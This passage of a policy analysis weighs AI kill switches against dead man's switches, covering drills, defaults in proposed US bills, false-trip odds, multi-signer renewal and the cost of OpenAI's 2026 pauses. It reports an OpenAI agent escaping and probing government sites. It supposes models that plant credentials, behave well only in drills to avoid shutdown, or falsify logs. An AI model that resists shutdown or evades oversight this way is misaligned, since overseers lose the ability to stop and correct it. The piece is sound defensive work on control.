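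The old model also has to be safe. If the new one misbehaved because of a training method used for both, the old one might have the same fault. And if an agent had already planted its own credentials in a hospital's systems, changing the model would not remove them. Essential services still need a way to work without AI for at least a few days, even if slowly.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls the practical effectiveness of this requirement debatable. In a hospital, for example, switching the system off would not be enough to reach a safe state.

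Large shutdowns can also endanger the electricity supply. When about 70 Virginia data centres dropped off the grid in July 2024, the grid operator PJM suddenly had more power than it needed. The grid coped with losing that demand, which was under 2,000 megawatts, but officials warned that a larger simultaneous drop could destabilise it, according to Awesome Capital. An order that stopped several of the largest AI campuses at once could approach that size, so grid operators should help plan it.

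### Drills that would show a switch works

Companies can test most of this before an emergency. CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn't Happening* (2026) argues for rehearsing the response to dangerous situations that leave no time to think, until that response is almost a reflex. As an example of a small failure that spread, it cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which began with a software bug in an alarm system and some overgrown trees and left 50 million people without power.

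A useful set of drills would test each link separately:

- **Stopping a job.** Somebody outside the team picks a running job at random and orders a stop. Inspectors time it using power and network meters that the model can't alter, since a dashboard could show a job as stopped when it wasn't.
- **Breaking the switch.** Engineers turn off the shutdown system itself and check that the models stop, as OpenAI says they should when Control Room fails.
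- **Losing the grid.** The operator cuts the grid supply with the generators ready to start, then triggers the switch and checks that the computers go off while the generators are running.
- **Finding a hidden copy.** A test team places a harmless program on the network with its own login. The security staff have to find it and revoke all its access.
- **Reaching a person.** An official rings the data centre at two on a Sunday morning and sees how long it takes to reach somebody who is allowed to act.
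- **Falling back.** A hospital or bank runs on the earlier model for an hour, and then for an hour without AI.

One successful test is weak evidence that a switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten would pass 30 drills in a row only about 4% of the time, so 30 passes would be good evidence that a switch fails less often than that. But a switch that fails one time in a hundred would pass all 30 about 74% of the time. Showing that a switch is that reliable takes hundreds of tests. That is practical for stopping single jobs in software but not for cutting power to a whole data centre, so the evidence that the power cut works will always be weaker.

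These odds also assume that nobody is trying to make the switch fail. A model trying to avoid shutdown might behave well in every drill, or interfere only when it could tell that the shutdown was real. In some drills, a skilled team assisted by AI agents should therefore try to keep a job running after the order to stop. An outside inspector should choose the drill dates so that neither the company nor the model can prepare. OpenAI's proposed safety cases would be a natural place to publish the results, though OpenAI admits that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

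## Should silence mean stop or carry on?

Suppose a model sets off an alert on a Friday evening, when the official who could order a shutdown is on a plane and the engineers who could vouch for the model have gone home. Even if the switch works perfectly, there has to be a default rule for what the model does until somebody gives an instruction. The default matters because the people responsible may be absent, unsure or still arguing when a decision is needed.

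### Three defaults

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody does anything | The model runs | The model runs | The model stops when its permission expires |
| Who must act to stop it | Homeland Security | The Commerce Secretary | Nobody |
| Who must act to keep it running | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever can renew the permission |
| If everyone falls silent after a stop | The model stays off | The model may run again after 45 or 90 days | The model stays off |
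| Who gains from delay | The developer before an order, the government after it | The developer, before and after an order | Whoever wants the model off |

If officials do nothing, the AI Kill Switch Act lets a model keep running before an order and keeps it off afterwards. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" order a restriction once an incident has occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. None of the three has a deadline, and the model runs while they confer. Once issued, the order never expires, and an unanswered petition fails.

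The FRONTIER Act favours the developer at both stages, because the Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing and make a new finding to extend it. Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer may therefore benefit from delay. If it requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the permitted 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The expiry date protects a company from an official who keeps its model off out of spite or neglect, but it could also let a dangerous model return if the department is too busy to act in time.

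With a dead man's switch, delay helps anyone who wants the model off, whether that person is a worried safety manager, a hostile official or an attacker who has cut the network cable.

Congress has so far preferred rules that take effect only when a person acts. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced another kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 24 September (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). But a law could combine all three defaults. Permission to train could lapse every week, an official could order a stop sooner, and that order could expire unless the official justified it again.

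### How long a lost system keeps running

The figures in this comparison are illustrative. Let T be the renewal interval and g the grace period, meaning the extra time between a missed renewal and the cut-off. Suppose people lose control of a model at a random moment and nobody renews its permission again. On average that moment falls halfway through an interval, so T/2 remains before the next renewal is due. The grace period then runs in full:

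Average time before the cut-off = T/2 + g

Longest time before the cut-off = T + g

With weekly renewal and one day's grace, a model keeps running for an average of 4.5 days after people lose control of it. The maximum is 8 days, when they lose control just after renewing.

OpenAI's September escape shows how slow a dead man's switch is. The automatic shutdown failed, but somebody stopped the run by hand about two and three-quarter hours after the agent got out. A timer with no grace period would need an interval of about five and a half hours to match that response on average. The engineers were at work and could have renewed the timer, so it would have helped only if they had refused to. A dead man's switch is therefore a poor substitute for a fast response team, but it is useful when nobody responds.

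### False trips

Shorter intervals give staff more chances to miss a renewal. If they miss one in a thousand, the chance of at least one false trip in a year of weekly renewals is 1 − 0.999^52, or about 5%.

| Renewal | Average time before the cut-off, with no grace period | Chance of at least one false trip in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 1% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 5% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 31% |
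| Every six hours | 3 hours | 77% |

A grace period can reduce false trips without making the worst case much longer. A lost model would run for 3.5 days on average under either a weekly renewal with no grace period or a daily renewal with three days' grace, but the longest it could run is seven days under the weekly rule and four under the daily one. Under the daily rule, staff would have to miss four renewals in a row before the switch fired. That would almost never happen if each miss had a separate cause. A flood or a broken server could cause all four, so the real chance is higher, though probably still well below 5% a year. The drawback is that staff would have to renew seven times as often, which gives renewing more opportunity to become a reflex.

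Tripwires also go off by mistake. OpenAI's monitoring system can stop a conversation automatically, and the company's guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the system "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity". A fair comparison includes both missed problems and false alarms for every design.

### The break-even condition

A dead man's switch is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

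E × W × H > F × C + R

- E is the chance, in a year, of an emergency that nobody answers.
- W is the chance that the switch works.
- H is the harm that stopping the model would avoid.
- F is the chance of a false trip in a year.
- C is the cost of a false trip.
- R is the cost of a year's renewals.

A false trip that idles a 100,000-chip training cluster for four days while staff look for the cause would cost about $19 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. With weekly renewals, false trips would cost about $1 million a year on average, and the renewals would cost another $1 million if each took $20,000 of staff time. If the chance of an unanswered emergency is one in a thousand each year and the switch works 80% of the time, the harm avoided when it works would have to exceed about $2.5 billion to justify the switch. Daily renewals would raise the annual cost to about $14 million, counting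 the possibility of several trips, and the threshold to about $18 billion.

Weekly renewal would be worthwhile if the chance of an unanswered emergency were above 1 in 400 a year, and daily renewal if it were above about 1 in 56. This assumes the harm avoided would be $1 billion, the amount of property damage at which California considers a risk catastrophic.

Daily renewal might still be the better choice, because H depends on how soon the switch fires. If a lost model did all its damage in the first two days, a weekly timer with no grace period would fire before the damage was complete only about 29% of the time, while a daily one always would.

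A company could measure everything on the right-hand side within a year or so, but nobody can yet estimate the left-hand side with any confidence. In the escapes that OpenAI has described, staff did eventually respond, so those cases are little help in estimating how often nobody would. Drills can measure how often a switch fails because of ordinary faults, but not how it would perform against a capable model that resisted. The harm could be anything from a wasted night's computing to a catastrophe. If the guesses for these three quantities are each ten times too high, their product is a thousand times too high. The formula shows what each camp has to believe, but it can't settle the argument between them.

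It also shows why companies and the public may disagree. The developer pays for all the false trips and renewals but might expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. In the weekly example, it would want the switch only if the total harm avoided exceeded about $25 billion. This mismatch is the best argument for making the switch a legal duty.

The AI Kill Switch Act could do more to raise W. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism could therefore fail during an emergency, as OpenAI's did in September, without leading to a penalty.

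### Any three of five, or all five

Giving several people a key to the renewal affects both kinds of error, in ways that depend on how many of them must sign. Suppose five people hold keys, and each is ill, asleep or out of contact for 2% of weekly renewals. Each would also wrongly sign 10% of the renewals that ought to fail, because of carelessness or a stolen login.

| | Any three of five must sign | All five must sign |
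|---|---|---|
| Renewals that fail because too few people are available | About 1 in 13,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Chance of at least one false trip in a year | 0.4% | Over 99% |
| Bad renewals that go through | About 1 in 117 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People who must refuse to stop the model | Three | One |
| People an attacker must corrupt to keep it running | Three | Five |

Requiring all five signatures would needlessly stop the cluster about five times a year, and a company would soon find a way round the rule. Requiring any three of the five is much more practical. It would let through more bad renewals than requiring all five, but far fewer than relying on a single signatory, who would wrongly sign one in ten.

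These figures hold only if key-holders make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same falsified log, they may all make the same mistake, and a fifth signature would add no protection. Giving them different evidence would help more than adding a sixth key. One might check network traffic, for example, while another reviews the model's test results.

With a kill switch, the keys stop the model instead of keeping it running, so a missing keyholder has the opposite effect. If five officials had to agree on a shutdown, the model would keep running while one of them was on a plane and couldn't be reached.

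### A key-holder who withholds renewal

A key-holder might refuse to sign until the company paid him. If renewal needs all five signatures, his threat is credible, because paying him a few million dollars would be cheaper than a trip, which costs the company $19 million. He could do it again the following week. He could also pretend to be ill, whereas someone who abused a kill switch would have to give a command that the system could record.

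If any three of the five signatories can renew, an extortionist who refuses to sign would need two accomplices to stop the run. But the same rule lets the others override an honest engineer who has noticed something they missed. The company shouldn't have to stop whenever one person objects, but it shouldn't be able to ignore the objection either. Anyone who refuses to sign could have to give written reasons to an outside inspector with the power to stop the run before the grace period ended. An extortionist would have difficulty giving reasons that the inspector would accept.

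The company also needs a way to replace a key-holder who is corrupt or has left. If managers can do this alone, they can replace anyone who refuses to sign. Requiring the inspector's consent would prevent that, but it would cause some delay when a key-holder resigns suddenly.

### What stopping cost OpenAI

The best evidence so far on C, the cost of stopping, comes from OpenAI, which halted part of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security standards, but gives no figure.

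Getting everything running again took longer than two weeks. OpenAI staff restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. A broad shutdown also stops research meant to make models safer, which is a reason to design switches that can stop one job at a time.

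A company that pauses alone can also fall behind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and their different positions on pausing might have put them on different release schedules. A legal duty that applied to both would remove some of the disadvantage of pausing, but not relative to companies abroad.

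The second pause followed the escape of 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had fixed and tested its network restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports. By then OpenAI had barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped, and TechSpot reported that the company planned a new run with better alignment.

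For the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, 11 idle days would cost about $53 million in rent. OpenAI's actual cost could have been lower, since the chips could do other work during a pause, or much higher, since abandoning a run wastes the computing already done and a delayed model earns nothing until its release.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. The company evidently finds pauses bearable when it chooses them. A dead man's switch that trips by mistake might do so near the end of an expensive run, but if the cluster has saved its progress, the stop shouldn't be more disruptive than a deliberate pause of the same length. The pauses are much weaker evidence of how disruptive it would be to cut off customers, since OpenAI described halting mainly its own training and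 research.

### Customers who need warning

Business continuity planning, which prepares an organisation to keep working when something it relies on fails, is a better guide to those costs. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies are already asking AI vendors for contract terms that would let them stop a system that misbehaves. She expects some opposition to the AI Kill Switch Act because the ability to stop a system is expensive to build. She also advises companies to decide in advance when to slow a system down and when to turn it off, to limit the risk without crippling technology they have paid for.

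A missed renewal would be easier to plan for than an emergency order, because it can come with a warning. Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its models in June. If a hospital needed 12 hours to move to an earlier model, a 12-hour grace period would be long enough, provided the developer had to announce every missed renewal immediately. But it would also let a lost model run for 12 more hours. A training cluster has no customers to warn, so its grace period could be half an hour.

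This suggests that the default should depend on how a developer is using the model. During training and internal use, silence should probably mean stop, because a false trip mostly costs the developer money and outsiders know least about the model at that stage. OpenAI has already built its research systems to stop model output if Control Room fails. For a released model that hospitals and banks rely on, one false trip could do more harm than the switch would ever prevent. Silence should mean carry on in that case, at least until customers have shown that they can manage without the model. An official should still be able to order a stop. That order should expire, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, but the department should have to publish its reasons if it lets a dangerous model return.

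### Trials that would settle the matter

Developers could begin with timers that record when they would have fired but don't cut anything off. About 3,000 renewals without a miss would give 95% confidence that staff miss fewer than one in a thousand. Ten clusters with daily renewals would produce that many in 300 days. They could then let a real timer run out on a few of the clusters and publish how long each took to restart and what the shutdown cost.

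Inspectors could also run a harder trial, of the key-holders themselves, by planting signs of an escape in the logs before some renewals and counting how many signed anyway. If all five missed the signs in the same logs, sharing the keys would be much less useful than calculated. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, according to McEachran. Those standards could include trials of this kind.

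Past incidents could help estimate E, the most important number and one that nobody knows. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could count how many of the 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's complaint went unanswered for an hour, a day or a week. If somebody always stopped the agent within a day, a weekly timer would have added almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on monitoring. If several incidents went unanswered for days, and key-holders caught most of the planted escapes, the case for requiring a dead man's switch during training would be strong. If key-holders signed nine in ten renewals despite planted evidence of an escape, a developer shouldn't rely on human renewal at all.
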